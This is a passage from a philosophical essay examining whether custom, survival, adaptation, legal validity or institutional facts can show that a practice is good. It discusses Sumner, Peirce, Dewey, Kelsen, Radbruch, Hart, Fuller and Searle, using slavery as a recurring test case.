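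Sumner does not always keep to this sense. He writes that everything in the mores of a time and place must count as justified for that time and place, and that it would be a great error to dismiss slavery as an old abuse. The reference publisher EBSCO accordingly summarises him as teaching that folkways which have existed and worked are their own justification. The context supports a more modest reading. Sumner is telling historians to find out why people accepted a custom before condemning it, and he says that judgements of good and evil consequences belong in plans for the future.

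The claim that mores prevent condemnation is about causes, and evidence can count against it. Sumner's example is that the best men of the seventeenth century had no doubt that witches existed and ought to burn. Yet in 1631, during some of the worst German persecutions, the Jesuit Friedrich Spee published a book arguing that torture was making innocent people confess. Sumner could reply that a few doubters show that the mores have already begun to weaken, but if he treated every critic as a sign of weakening, the existence of critics could not be evidence against his theory.

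Spee appealed to a standard his society already held. His readers believed that courts should not punish the innocent, and he showed them that the trials did. Sumner's theory allows for this kind of criticism, because he thinks that mores come under a strain to be consistent with one another. A reformer has a harder task when the custom she attacks fits well with her society's other mores. If "wrong" meant "contrary to the mores", an abolitionist in a society that wholly accepted slavery would be mistaken to call it wrong. Her statement would become true only once she had persuaded enough people, so she could not use its truth to persuade them.

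An outsider has a similar problem. Sumner allows that other societies and later generations may judge a people's mores. But if each side only reports what its own society accepts, a visitor who says "this is wrong" and a local who says "this is right" are not disagreeing. Spencer had seen this difficulty. Using the crude ethnography of his day, he imagined a European trying to justify his horror of murder to a Fijian who thought killing honourable. In *Good and Bad Conduct* he says the European can do this only by showing that people live better where they follow his rule. Well-being may not be all that matters, but the two men can at least disagree about whether the rule promotes it.

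Sumner has a second sense of "good" that allows this kind of argument. In this sense, mores are good if they are well adapted to the conditions and interests of the people who live by them, and bad if they are not. He applies this test freely, for example to a group in southern Africa who ate no goat's flesh although goats were their most numerous livestock, and to people in India who died because they thought their religion forbade the medicine that might have cured them. An outsider or a reformer could call such customs bad, however old they were. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related appeal to adaptiveness today.

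In his 1907 *Review of Folkways by William Graham Sumner*, the philosopher James Hayden Tufts noticed that Sumner treated ethics as harmful meddling yet criticised the mores of his own day by plainly ethical standards. Sumner had even written that free and rational criticism of the mores was essential to a society's welfare. Tufts suggested that Sumner's real target was moral theory that ignores welfare. If so, Sumner judged the mores by welfare, and a custom does not meet that standard merely by being accepted.

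The test of adaptation still needs to specify whose interests count. Slavery was well adapted to the interests of planters. Sumner writes that before the Civil War white and Black southerners "lived in peace and concord", each growing up in the customary ways. But tens of thousands of enslaved people ran away, and in 1831 Nat Turner led an armed revolt in Virginia. Saying that southern society accepted slavery leaves these people out of that society. Sumner recognised the general danger, warning that the supposed interests of a nation are often those of a ruling clique which everyone else has to serve. A test that counted enslaved people's interests equally would condemn slavery, but the planters' mores did not include the rule that everyone counts equally, and the long survival of those mores could not supply it.

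## Peirce and Dewey on habits and ideals, 1898 to 1939

Sumner thought that people get their moral standards from customs they absorb as children. In 1898 Charles Sanders Peirce described morality in nearly the same way, and he advised people to follow those customs. In 1903 he asked which ideals a person could pursue forever. He treated the ability to last as a test of an ideal, although he rejected the view that mere survival has any value.

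### Custom as a guide in 1898

In *Vitally Important Truths*, written for a series of lectures he gave in 1898, Peirce defined morality as "behaving as you were brought up to behave". A moral man obeys the traditional maxims of his community without discussing them. He refuses to marry his sister even if he can't find the flaw in an argument for doing so, because he trusts the feelings that custom has given him more than his own reasoning. Peirce called this attitude sentimental conservatism and thought it sane. He considered ethics, meaning reasoning about the basis of morality, useless for such decisions, though he granted that studying it was civilising as long as it did not affect the student's conscience.

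One of Peirce's reasons, as the philosopher Cheryl Misak explains, was that people facing a vital decision need a definite conclusion promptly, while science works over generations. Atkins, in *Peirce and the Conduct of Life*, adds that Peirce considered philosophy infantile compared with physics and chemistry. Peirce was replying to his friend William James, who wanted people to live by their ethical and religious theories and believed that the true theory would be the one that survived by gaining champions. Peirce found this appalling. Atkins illustrates the difference with a man who can extend his sick mother's life, but only by using resources that would do more good elsewhere. If the man is an act utilitarian, someone who believes that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness, then on James's view he should not extend her life. Peirce would say that the man's theory should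 count for little and that nobody should blame him for ignoring it.

Peirce recognised that a conservative might reflect that he could have been born a Brahmin with a traditional sentiment in favour of suttee, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. He admitted that this thought tempts the conservative to become a radical, but answered only that relying on one's deepest sentiments is still the wisest plan on the whole. This answer does nothing to protect the widow from a sentiment that favours burning her. His friend Victoria Welby objected that his view would preserve customs that had once helped people to grow but now stunted them. Peirce's own sentiments also give reason to doubt his plan, since he opposed women's suffrage and universal male suffrage.

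Atkins replies that Peirce later relied less on traditional sentiments and more on instinctive ones. This might deal with suttee, which is learned. But suspicion of strangers may be instinctive, and Huxley had already pointed out that immoral feelings evolved along with moral ones. In any case, Peirce was offering guidance on how to act, and a person who follows a custom because he has no time to examine it has not shown that it is good.

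### The three normative sciences

Peirce soon decided that philosophers did need to say what is good. *Towards the silvery peak* (Boero, 2014) dates the change to 1901 and 1902, when Peirce stopped treating ethics as a practical art concerned with duty and began treating it as the study of a person's ultimate end.

Liszka (2024), in *The role of the normative sciences in the evolution of Peirce’s pragmatism*, traces the change to a worry about pragmatism, Peirce's doctrine that the meaning of a claim lies in how it would guide action. To say that diamonds are hard is partly to say that anyone who wants to cut glass should use one. That advice is as useful to a burglar as to a glazier. In the first of his 1903 Harvard lectures, Peirce worked out how an insurer could make the most profit. If it sells *n* policies at price *p*, and a fraction *q* of them each lead to a loss of *l*, its profit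 is *n*(*p* − *ql*). An insurer that sells 1,000 policies at $30 each, with a 2% chance of a $1,000 loss on each, can expect to make $10,000. Liszka points out that a drug cartel could use the same reasoning. The formula would also have worked for the American companies that insured slaveholders against the deaths of their slaves in the 1840s and 1850s.

Peirce therefore made logic depend on two other studies, ethics and esthetics, and called all three normative sciences because they concern what ought to be. Logic is the study of how to reason to reach the truth. Ethics is the study of which ends people are prepared to adopt deliberately, and which actions fit those ends. Esthetics, in Peirce's unusual sense, is the study of which ideals are admirable in themselves.

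Peirce argues that logic depends on ethics, and ethics on esthetics. Reasoning is voluntary, so judging an inference is one way of judging an action. An action is right if it conforms to an end that the agent has deliberately adopted. If that end is not a means to anything further, it can be recommended only as admirable, and esthetics studies what is admirable. Liszka (2017), in *Peirce’s esthetics as a science of ideal ends*, contrasts this with Kant's view that people should pursue the good because reason commands it. Peirce's answer is that people can come to love the good.

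Peirce used this order against the English statistician Karl Pearson, to whom he attributed the maxim that all our action should aim at perpetuating our biological stock. Peirce asked why the stock's survival would be a fine thing, and whether nothing in the world was admirable except "copulation and swarming". Moore published his open-question argument in the same year, but Peirce's objection does not depend on what the word "good" means, because Pearson would have needed to give a reason for admiring survival however he used the word.

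### What makes an aim ultimate

Peirce described what an ultimate end would have to be like in his fifth Harvard lecture, in a passage that the editors of his *Collected Papers* titled *Ethical and Esthetical Goodness*. He warned his audience that his opinions on ethics were much less mature than his logic, and that he was not even sure there was a science of esthetics. His argument runs as follows:

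1. An ultimate aim is one that a person would pursue under all possible circumstances, even if the facts were quite different from what they are.
2. An aim that nobody can adopt and consistently pursue is therefore not an ultimate aim, and Peirce calls it a bad one.
3. To last indefinitely, an aim has to suit the free development of the agent's own esthetic quality, roughly the direction in which his tastes would grow if nothing forced them.
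4. It also has to be an aim that experience will not eventually upset, as the outside world reacts to what the agent does.
5. An aim can meet both conditions only if the agent's free development and the pressure of experience lead towards parts of one esthetic whole.

Peirce thought that ethics could not establish whether people can attain an ultimate aim. He compared their position to the end of a hand of whist, when only three tricks remain. A player who needs one more trick assumes that the cards are distributed so that he can win it, because otherwise his choice of card makes no difference. In the same way, Peirce argued, people should adopt the only aim that could be ultimate and hope that they can attain it. He added that all experience favours this hope, but he gave no examples.

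Peirce's argument can help us tell which failures to last count against an ideal. If stronger neighbours overrun a just community, that is a contingent fact about the neighbours, and people elsewhere can still pursue the community's ideals. On Peirce's account, an aim fails only if people who pursued it for long enough would have to give it up whatever their surroundings. Historians could never establish this by measuring how long an ideal has lasted. Peirce himself says that we cannot identify an ultimate aim through sciences of particular facts, so he gives up the main attraction of a persistence standard, which was that people could check it.

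Peirce also makes a much stronger claim in the same lecture. Once someone unfalteringly adopts an aim that he can consistently pursue, it is beyond all criticism "except the quite impertinent criticism of outsiders". The only moral evil, Peirce says, is not to have an ultimate aim. He now treats consistent pursuit as sufficient to put an aim beyond reproach, not just necessary for a good ultimate aim. By "impertinent" he may mean irrelevant rather than rude, but either way outsiders have no standing to criticise the aim.

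The argument is that people criticise a means by appealing to an end, and a lesser end by appealing to a higher one, so someone who has reached his ultimate aim has nothing higher to appeal to. If conscience objects without giving a further reason, Peirce asks why the person should pay it more attention than the hooting of an owl. The argument shows at most that the person cannot criticise his aim from within, which does not make the aim good.

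Esthetics was supposed to settle that, but Peirce's fifth lecture gives it almost no basis for doing so. Peirce suggests that an object is esthetically good if its many parts combine to give the whole a single immediate quality, whatever that quality is. By this standard, the Alps were esthetically good even in earlier times, when they terrified people. He concludes that nothing is esthetically bad, and he is inclined to doubt that anything is esthetically better than anything else. Liszka observes that this standard is useless for evaluating anything. It also conflicts with the first lecture, where Peirce gave esthetics the task of dividing possible states of things into the admirable and the unadmirable. Liszka proposes to rescue the science by studying which arrangements tend to evoke admiration and which evoke fear or nausea. But crowds have admired conquerors, so finding out what people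 admire would not establish what deserves admiration.

### Three tests and the growth of reasonableness

Peirce offered more practical tests in the Lowell Lectures, which he gave in Boston later in 1903. In *Ideals of Conduct* he lists three considerations that support an ideal: the conduct seems fine in itself, it is consistent, and people have considered the general effect of carrying it out thoroughly. A man who admires unlimited generosity may find that it conflicts with what he wants for his children, or that he would soon have nothing left to give. In the same lectures Peirce says that people judge the general effect by its esthetic quality. Two of the three tests therefore depend on esthetics, so if esthetics cannot rank ideals, only consistency remains.

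Peirce thought these tests almost exactly parallel to tests of reasoning. Some ways of reasoning are good because anyone who persists in them must approach the truth. Suppose 70% of the balls in an urn are black, and a woman repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. Her first ten draws may include only five black balls, but the proportion will settle near 70% if she continues. Persistence helps her because the urn's composition doesn't depend on anyone sampling it. If the parallel is exact, some ideals must be admirable whether or not anyone goes on pursuing them. Living by an ideal for a long time would then be a way to discover its worth, but would not increase it.

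Peirce's own candidate for the highest good was the growth of "concrete reasonableness", by which he meant general ideas becoming embodied in habits and laws. For example, the principle that nobody should be the judge in his own case becomes concrete as judges withdraw from their relatives' cases, courts arrange replacements, and litigants come to expect both. Peirce believed the whole universe was developing in this direction and would never finish. In *The Normative Sciences, the Sign Universe, Self-control and Rationality*, Sørensen and Thellefsen argue that his normative sciences make no sense apart from this cosmology. People can control their own conduct, so their part is to help make the world more reasonable when it is up to them.

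The slave codes of the American South also turned a general idea into law and habit. They defined who was a slave, barred slaves from testifying against white people, and gave patrols the power to search and whip slaves. If reasonableness is only order, these codes made the world more reasonable. White (1999) identifies a related difficulty in *Peirce's Summum Bonum and the Ethical Views of C. I. Lewis*. Lewis, an American philosopher, had suggested in a letter to White that he might repair his theory of obligation with Peirce's highest good. But he also held that empirical facts alone never determine what is obligatory, and whether the universe is growing more orderly is an empirical question. White argues that Lewis could not define obligatory acts as those that contribute to this growth in order without giving up that principle.

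In a manuscript from about 1903, Peirce came closest to defining the good as what lasts. Liszka reports that Peirce classified the ends people might adopt, including pleasure and the continued existence of a person or of the human race. The last kind of end was an ideal that nobody can define in advance, except as "that which tends to realize itself in the long run". Taken alone, these words would make any eventual winner good. In a related manuscript that Liszka quotes, the ideal is the result of "a process recognized as productive of the good". This wording excludes victory by massacre, but people who use it must be able to recognise which processes produce good before they see the result.

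### A cruel aim that nobody abandons

Suppose a landowning caste makes the mastery of another people its ultimate aim. Its members want mastery for its own sake and would keep it up even if it lost them money. They teach their children to find it noble, and for four hundred years none of them wavers. By Peirce's stronger claim, they have avoided the only moral evil, which is to have no ultimate aim. The people they rule do not share the aim, so on this view their complaints are the impertinent criticism of outsiders.

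Peirce could reply that an ultimate aim must be possible to pursue under all circumstances, and that the caste could not rule its subjects if a plague killed them all. But by the same reasoning, curing malaria would not be part of a good ultimate aim, since doctors could not pursue it in a world without malaria. The caste could also restate its aim as mastering whoever is weaker.

The condition about experience is more promising. Slaves run away, break tools and revolt, and their masters live with guards and fear. If resistance eventually upsets every such arrangement, mastery cannot be an ultimate aim. Historians would have to settle whether it does, but even if it does, this seems the wrong reason to condemn mastery. A caste that terrorised its subjects into complete submission would meet the condition better than a milder one whose subjects could organise, so the victims' weakness would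 count in favour of the aim.

Peirce also required an aim to suit the agent's free development, and he thought that no narrow or selfish aim ever proves satisfactory. The caste might meet both conditions, since its members may be quite unselfish towards one another and their tastes have grown up around mastery. Liszka widens the requirement. He holds that a highest good must attract most of the people who have to bring it about, and that a social order has failed if most of those who live in it feel fear and resentment. Slavery on this scale fails Liszka's test immediately, but only because he counts the slaves. In his lecture Peirce mentions only "the agent", and the caste would say that its slaves are not agents whose development matters.

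Peirce's theory of inquiry gives him a stronger reply. He thought the truth is what investigators would agree on if they inquired for long enough, and that whole generations could delay this agreement by thinking perversely. He expected conduct controlled by ethical reason to settle in a similar way. On this view, the caste's four hundred years of conviction does not show that it was right, because its members were not inquiring.

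Liszka develops this into an account of a self-correcting community, whose members are willing to inquire, admit error and change course. Drawing on Karl-Otto Apel, Jürgen Habermas and other philosophers, he adds that such a community must let inquirers and the people affected take part as equals, and that nobody may use force to win an argument. He takes Peirce's "reasonableness" to cover all these practices. The caste fails this standard because it silences the people best placed to report what mastery is like.

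Liszka's reading is the most defensible form of Peirce's view, partly because it requires only the habit of correcting customs to last. Particular customs can come and go, as medical treatments do. But doctors can correct a treatment because they already want their patients to recover. Liszka says that the corresponding aim for customs is improvement, and asks who but the lowest run of humanity does not want to make things better. The caste also wants to make things better, but by "better" it means more secure mastery. The rule of equal participation excludes that aim, so the caste will ask why it should accept the rule. One reason is that slaves know things about slavery that their masters do not. The caste could accept this reason and collect the slaves' testimony without caring about their pain.

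In *The Fitness of an Ideal*, Massecar (2013) pays more attention to where a community's ideals come from. On his reading, they build up from the practices of a whole culture, which have given its members a stable set of beliefs. People who threw out all of these at once would have nothing firm to reason from and would probably go wrong. They should instead deliberate critically about their ideals and let the results pass slowly back into practice. A long-standing ideal therefore deserves consideration, but people may still reject it. This account reconciles much of what Peirce said in 1898 with his later view, because custom supplies the ideals and self-controlled criticism revises them.

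Some of the ideas that a slaveholding culture passes down are reasons for keeping slaves. Critics can still appeal to other inherited ideas, as Spee did against the witch trials, but if a culture's ideals all support one another, its members may deliberate carefully and still change nothing.

### Dewey on the desired and the desirable

John Dewey, who had attended Peirce's logic classes as a graduate student, also thought that morality begins as custom. He compared it to language, which grew out of cries and gestures without anyone reasoning it out. Once people could speak, they could argue, even about how to speak. Likewise, custom gives people habits of thought that they can use to change their customs. Dewey therefore saw no need for a moral authority outside custom, and thought the choice was between more and less intelligent customs.

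Parker (2003) argues in *Reconstructing the Normative Sciences* that the normative sciences set Peirce apart from James and Dewey. Dewey had no separate science of what is admirable in itself. In *Logical Conditions of a Scientific Treatment of Morality*, published in the year of Peirce's Harvard lectures, he opposed resting ethical judgements on intuition or on conceptions that do not come from experience. His reason was that nobody can correct a purely immediate judgement by thinking about it. Peirce's ideals are open to this objection, since he wanted people to admire them without any further reason and could not say why one such admiration was better than another.

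Dewey relied on a distinction between the desired and the desirable rather than on admiration. He drew it in *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) and developed it in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). The fact that people desire something raises the question of whether it is desirable but does not settle it. To answer that question, they have to find out what would bring the thing about and what else would follow, and then see whether they still want it.

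Dewey illustrated this with a comic story by Charles Lamb. Some villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and from then on they burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey said that if ends had their value regardless of the means, this practice would not be ridiculous. Villagers who consider the houses they lose will look for a less destructive way to cook, and will see that eating pork was never worth losing a house.

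For Dewey, a custom's long life shows only that enough people wanted it and could keep it going. They may never have examined its conditions or consequences. Mill had made a similar point, but his test of custom took the end as given. Dewey thought that what people learn about the means should also change their ends, so the value of an end did not have to come from outside inquiry.

### Whether the inquiry presupposes a value

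In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey described sympathetic critics who thought he relied too heavily on intelligence. They held that intellect can at most find better ways to reach the ends people are used to, and that only a new affection can give people new ends. Dewey answered that thought also clarifies impulses. A man who examines his wish for revenge may discover that he actually wanted an apology.

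The planter is a harder case, because he may learn through inquiry that his sales separate mothers from their children, and that both suffer for years, and still want to own slaves. If "desirable" means "what a person would want after full inquiry", slavery is then desirable for him. Morton White made a related objection to Dewey in 1949. He argued that on Dewey's account, calling a thing desirable is like calling it red, which means roughly that it looks red to normal people in normal light. Nobody concludes that it ought to look red, so it is unclear why people ought to desire what they would desire under suitable conditions.

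A defender can reply that someone who asks what to want has already decided to be guided by what he finds out. That explains why the planter should consider facts that bear on his own concerns, but it gives him no reason to start caring about the mothers.

Dewey accepted that inquiry begins with values. People start to inquire when things they already care about conflict, and they test each concern against the others. No value is permanently exempt from this testing, so he thought nobody needs an ultimate value to begin. Scientists seem to have worked this way. According to *Normative Science* (2022), a chapter on Peirce, judgements about which types of theory or evidence are good must depend on the experience of inquiring. But scientists who disagree about evidence usually want to explain the same things. Andrade argues in *Peirce's Imaginative Community* that a community can inquire together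 only if it pursues the same goal. Planters and slaves do not share a goal on the question of slavery, so by this argument they could not inquire into it together.

Dewey's best answer to the planter comes from an earlier book, *Democracy and Education* (1916), where he judged a society by how many interests its members share and how freely they deal with other groups. A gang of thieves does badly on both counts, and so does a plantation. Dewey wrote that in societies without shared experience, the influences that educate some people into masters educate others into slaves. Slavery fails by both measures however long it lasts. But Dewey said he found these measures by picking out the desirable traits of communities that actually exist. A planter who surveyed the same communities could pick out rank and obedience instead, and add that these had lasted longer.

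## Law, institutions and the attempt to derive "ought" from "is", 1900 to 1964

A statute is a rule that somebody made on a known date, yet people take it to settle what they ought to do. If any ordinary fact can produce an "ought", the fact that a parliament passed a statute is a likely candidate. Between 1900 and 1964 several jurists and philosophers tried to explain how such a fact could bind anyone.

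### Jellinek on how habits become norms

In his general theory of the state, published in 1900, the jurist Georg Jellinek used the phrase "normative force of the factual" for people's tendency to infer rules from whatever regularly happens. *The Normative Force of the Factual*, a 2019 collection of essays on the idea, adds that people then treat departures from the regular pattern as offences. Students who have sat in the same seats for three weeks will resent a newcomer who takes one, although nobody assigned the seats. Jellinek thought this tendency helped explain how law begins and how a government that seized power comes to seem lawful. He also described an opposite tendency, in which people form an idea of a higher justice and press for the law to match it.

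Jellinek's observation supports only the claim that facts cause people to believe in norms, which is weaker than his phrase's suggestion that facts create norms. Bezemek (2019), in *The 'Normative Force of the Factual'*, mentions a fellow contributor's more exact label, the "regarded-as-normative power of the factual". A planter's child who sees slaves obey their owner every day will come to think that they ought to, just as the students came to think that they had a right to their seats. Any regular practice can produce such a belief, so the belief is no evidence that the practice is right. Jellinek himself wrote that law evaluates a state of affairs and so never coincides with it.

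### Kelsen on effectiveness and validity

Jellinek held that the state has two sides, one for sociologists to explain by causes and one for jurists to describe by norms. *Kelsen, Jellinek, and the Sociology of State* (Adair-Toteff, 2025) recounts how the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who had studied under Jellinek at Heidelberg, rejected this theory. Kelsen wanted legal theory to deal with norms alone and denied that any fact could be the reason a norm is binding.

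In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen points out that a bandit's order to hand over money is not binding, even if the bandit can enforce it. A tax inspector's demand is binding because a norm authorises the inspector to make it. Another norm must authorise that one, and Kelsen follows the chain in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, an extract from his later *Pure Theory of Law*. A hanging, for example, is a lawful execution and not a murder because a judge ordered it under a criminal statute, a legislature passed the statute, and the constitution gave the legislature its power. The constitution may have replaced an older one by proper amendment, but eventually the chain reaches a first constitution that no earlier law authorised. Kelsen says jurists then have to presuppose a basic norm that people ought to behave as the constitution prescribes.

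Effectiveness still matters. The law against theft remains valid when a particular thief escapes, but a rule that nobody ever obeys or applies eventually loses its validity. A whole legal order loses its validity when people stop obeying and applying most of it. Kelsen calls effectiveness "a condition, not the reason of validity". He compares it to food, which a man needs in order to stay alive although being alive is not the same as being fed. His reasoning has this form:

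1. People ought to behave according to the constitution that is actually established and effective.
2. This constitution is actually established and effective.
3. So people ought to behave according to this constitution.

Hume had asked writers on morality to explain how they got from "is" to "ought", and Kelsen does so by stating the missing premise, a basic norm that jurists presuppose. His treatment of revolutions shows how much also depends on whether people obey the constitution. If rebels overthrow a monarchy and people come to obey their new constitution, jurists presuppose a new basic norm and count the rebels as lawmakers, but if the revolt fails, jurists treat the same acts as high treason.

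A persistence standard comes closer to the truth in law than in ethics, because a legal order remains valid only while people generally obey it. But a norm's legal validity means only that it belongs to a legal system in force, whatever the norm's merits. Kelsen says that any kind of content might be law, so the slave codes of the American South were as legally valid as the laws against theft.

Anyone who infers moral merit from legal validity must treat Kelsen's first premise, the basic norm, as a moral principle, and Kelsen doesn't defend it as one. The basic norm is what people assume when they treat a constitution as binding. Kelsen thinks jurists must presuppose it if they are to treat officials' acts as law and not merely as force, but an anarchist can decline to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* describes the basic norm as crucial to Kelsen's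 account of how law can be normative at all.

### Radbruch's formula

After 1945, German courts had to decide whether to recognise the statutes of the Nazi state. Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and former minister of justice, had previously taught that the wickedness of a statute did not affect its validity. In *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946), he blamed that doctrine, which he called positivism and summed up in the slogan "a law is a law", for leaving German lawyers defenceless. He also thought positivists could not explain why statutes bind anyone, since they could point only to the power behind them, and power, he wrote, can produce the "must" of compulsion but never the "ought" of obligation.

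Radbruch did not want judges to disregard every unjust statute. Any statute, however bad, has some value because it creates legal certainty, which lets people know in advance what the courts will do. A judge should therefore normally apply an enacted statute even when it is unjust and does the public no good. Radbruch allowed two exceptions, which lawyers now call his formula:

- When the conflict between a statute and justice becomes intolerable, the statute has to give way.
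- When legislators deliberately betray equality, which he considered the core of justice, what they enact is not law at all.

Radbruch placed in the second group every Nazi statute that treated people as subhuman and denied them human rights. American slave codes would belong there too, although some had been in force for nearly two centuries. He gave established law the benefit of the doubt, much as Burke did established institutions, but because of its certainty rather than its age.

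Radbruch admitted that he could not define the intolerable cases more precisely. He worried that if judges could strike down statutes on their own initiative, Germans would again lose the legal certainty they had just gone twelve years without. He therefore wanted to reserve that power for a higher court or the legislature.

One case Radbruch discussed was that of Puttfarken, a clerk who during the war had denounced a merchant named Göttig for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A court sentenced Göttig to death, and after the war another court convicted Puttfarken as an accomplice to murder. That verdict implied that Göttig's judges were murderers. Radbruch thought such an informer could be convicted without condemning the judges. If Puttfarken had wanted Göttig dead and had used the court as his instrument, he had committed murder himself.

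### Hart and Fuller on the wartime informer

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Radbruch with a similar case in a Harvard lecture, published as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). In 1944 a German woman who wanted to be rid of her husband reported him for insulting Hitler while he was home on leave. She had no legal duty to do so. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 West German prosecutors charged her with illegally depriving him of his liberty, a crime under the code of 1871. She replied that the court had imprisoned him under a statute then in force.

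Hart wrote that the appeal court convicted her by holding that the Nazi statute was contrary to the conscience of all decent people and therefore invalid. After the lawyer H. O. Pappe examined the judgment, Hart conceded in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the court had in fact convicted her without striking down the statute, much as Radbruch would have convicted Puttfarken. Hart's version is best treated as a hypothetical case, but it still shows what is at stake when a court uses Radbruch's formula.

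Hart thought both honest options were bad. The court could let the woman go, which would leave a vicious act unpunished, or the legislature could pass an openly retrospective law to punish her for something that had been legal when she did it. A court could also convict her by declaring that the statute had never been law, but it would then be pretending that it was sacrificing no principle.

Hart also thought that Radbruch had greatly overrated the importance of legal validity. Radbruch wrote as if people ought to obey any valid law, so disobedience could be justified only by denying that the rule was law. Hart preferred to say that "laws may be law but too evil to be obeyed". Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, who had insisted on separating law from morals, had also believed that people should resist sufficiently wicked laws. Hart thought it naive to suppose that their doctrine had made Germans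 submissive.

As part of his case, Hart argued that the word "ought" implies some standard, but not necessarily a moral one. A poisoner whose victim survives may say, "I ought to have given her a second dose," meaning that a second dose would have achieved his aim. Likewise, the sentence a Nazi judge ought to impose by the regime's standards could be the one that would best terrorise the public.

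Hart admitted a limited overlap between law and morals. People who want to survive alongside one another need rules against violence and theft, and a legal system that protected nobody from either would be pointless. Courts that apply general rules also have to treat like cases alike. But a legal system can meet both requirements by protecting only the slaveholders and applying hideous laws to everyone else with perfect impartiality. Hart accepted that such societies had legal systems. He added that the people a system refuses to protect have no reason to obey it except fear, and have every moral reason to revolt.

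The American jurist Lon Fuller disagreed in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), which appeared in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review*. He argued that making any law requires an internal "morality of order". Legislators have to publish their rules, for example, and courts have to apply the rules as written. The Nazi regime used secret and retrospective statutes, and its courts ignored the wording of statutes when it suited them. Fuller pointed out that the main statute in the informer case covered private remarks only if the speaker should have realised that they would reach the public. A man talking to his wife at home might reasonably have expected his remarks to stay private. Fuller could therefore doubt that the husband's conviction was lawful without relying on the wickedness of the statute.

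Fuller too would have preferred a retrospective law, but because it would mark a break with the past. He also thought Hart could not explain why a judge would feel torn between a wicked statute and his conscience. If law has no moral claim on anyone, Fuller wrote, the judge's dilemma is like choosing between feeding a starving man and "being mimsy with the borogoves".

Hart could answer that a judge in a decent legal system has moral reasons to apply even its bad laws, because people rely on the courts to be predictable, but that a judge in a vile enough system has no such reasons. Fuller's standards also give weaker grounds for condemning slave law than Nazi law, because Southern legislatures published their slave codes and courts applied them in detailed, reasoned judgments for generations. Leslie Green's *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals* (2008) adds that some kinds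 of immorality are possible only through law. For example, a planter needed courts and registered deeds to mortgage an enslaved child.

Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, complains that positivists resolve the puzzle of unjust law too easily when they let a judge say that a statute is valid but too unjust to apply. His complaint is serious for a judge who has sworn to apply the law and must decide a case. But it does not affect Hart's answer to persistence standards, because Hart needed to show only that a rule can be both fully in force and wicked.

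### Searle's five lines

Hart and Kelsen both kept facts and moral obligations apart. Six years after Hart's lecture, the American philosopher John Searle tried to bring facts and obligations together. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), he offered a counterexample to the is-ought gap. In short form, its five lines are:

1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars" to Smith.
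2. Jones promised Smith the money.
3. Jones thereby placed himself under an obligation to pay it.
4. Jones is under that obligation.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith.

Searle adds premises to connect the lines and claims that none of them is a value judgement. To get from the words to the promise, he adds the fact that, in English, anyone who utters those words under certain conditions makes a promise. These conditions can be checked by observation, and they are that Jones is conscious, speaks English, means what he says, is not acting in a play, and so on.

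Searle thinks the third line follows from the definition of a promise. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, whereas someone who only announces his plans for tomorrow takes on no obligation.

The last two lines need the qualification "other things being equal". Smith may have released Jones from the debt, which ends the obligation. Or Jones may need the money for an emergency, in which case he still has the obligation but perhaps ought not to fulfil it. Deciding whether such a reason is good enough often requires a value judgement. But Searle argues that in many cases nobody has any reason to offer against paying, so no such judgement is needed. If critics still suspect a hidden evaluation, the qualification can be moved into the conclusion, "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay", and Searle would still have derived an "ought".

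He insists that this "ought" does not depend on what Jones wants, and that Jones ought to pay even if he would gain nothing by keeping his word.

Searle's explanation relies on institutional facts, such as marriages and debts, which exist only because people accept certain rules. Without such rules, Jones could still make the same sounds, but they would not be a promise. Searle thought philosophers had found the gap between "is" and "ought" so convincing because they had considered only facts that don't depend on rules, such as a man's height.

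### Hare's reply and Searle's answer

R. M. Hare replied to Searle in *The Promising Game* (1964) by attacking the premise that Searle had presented as a mere report of English usage. Hare compared promising to baseball. Someone who knows the game can take a description of where the ball and the batter were at a given moment and conclude that the batter is out, and then that he ought to leave the field. An anthropologist could learn to predict when players will call a man "out" and still have no view about whether he ought to leave. She can conclude that he ought to leave only if she accepts the rules of baseball as rules for what he is to do.

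Hare thought that the word "promise" works in the same way. It has a use only because enough people accept the principle that one ought to keep one's promises. Someone who fully accepts the word has therefore also accepted the principle, which is a substantive one that a person could reject. On this view, Searle assumed his conclusion in the second line, without saying so, by asking readers to talk as participants in the institution.

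Searle had already replied to this kind of objection in his article. He distinguished questions asked within an institution from questions asked about it, as John Rawls had done for practices in 1955. People can reasonably disagree about the question "Ought we to have an institution of promising?", which is about the institution. "Ought one to keep one's promises?" is a question within it, and Searle thought it as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. He also considered the critic who rewrites his conclusion as "according to them, Jones ought to pay", as an anthropologist might report it. Searle replied that an argument made of such reports does not show that anything is wrong with the original argument.

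Searle answered his critics in *Speech Acts* (1969). He argued that anyone who seriously and literally states that Jones promised is already committed to Jones having an obligation, whether or not they approve of promising. He also narrowed his conclusion to the claim that, as regards his obligation to pay Smith, Jones ought to pay.

Searle was right that "Jones made a promise, but he took on no obligation whatever" is a misuse of words, but Hare was also right that a person can understand all the words and still refuse to be guided by them. A visitor may agree that a villager has broken a taboo and, by the rules of the village, ought to spend a week alone in a hut, yet think that the villager should not do so. Leo Zaibert and Barry Smith, in *The Varieties of Normativity*, call Searle's "ought" a humble one that differs dramatically from the "ought" of moral philosophy, and point out that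 Searle himself set aside the question of whether promising is a good or an evil institution.

### A slave's duty to obey

The same method gives an "ought" for a slave. Suppose a planter named Carter has bought a woman in Virginia, and she later gives birth to a daughter, Ann:

1. Ann was born in Virginia in 1840 to a woman whom Carter had bought.
2. Ann was Carter's slave.
3. Ann was under an obligation to obey Carter.
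4. Carter told Ann to cut tobacco.
5. Other things being equal, Ann ought to cut tobacco.

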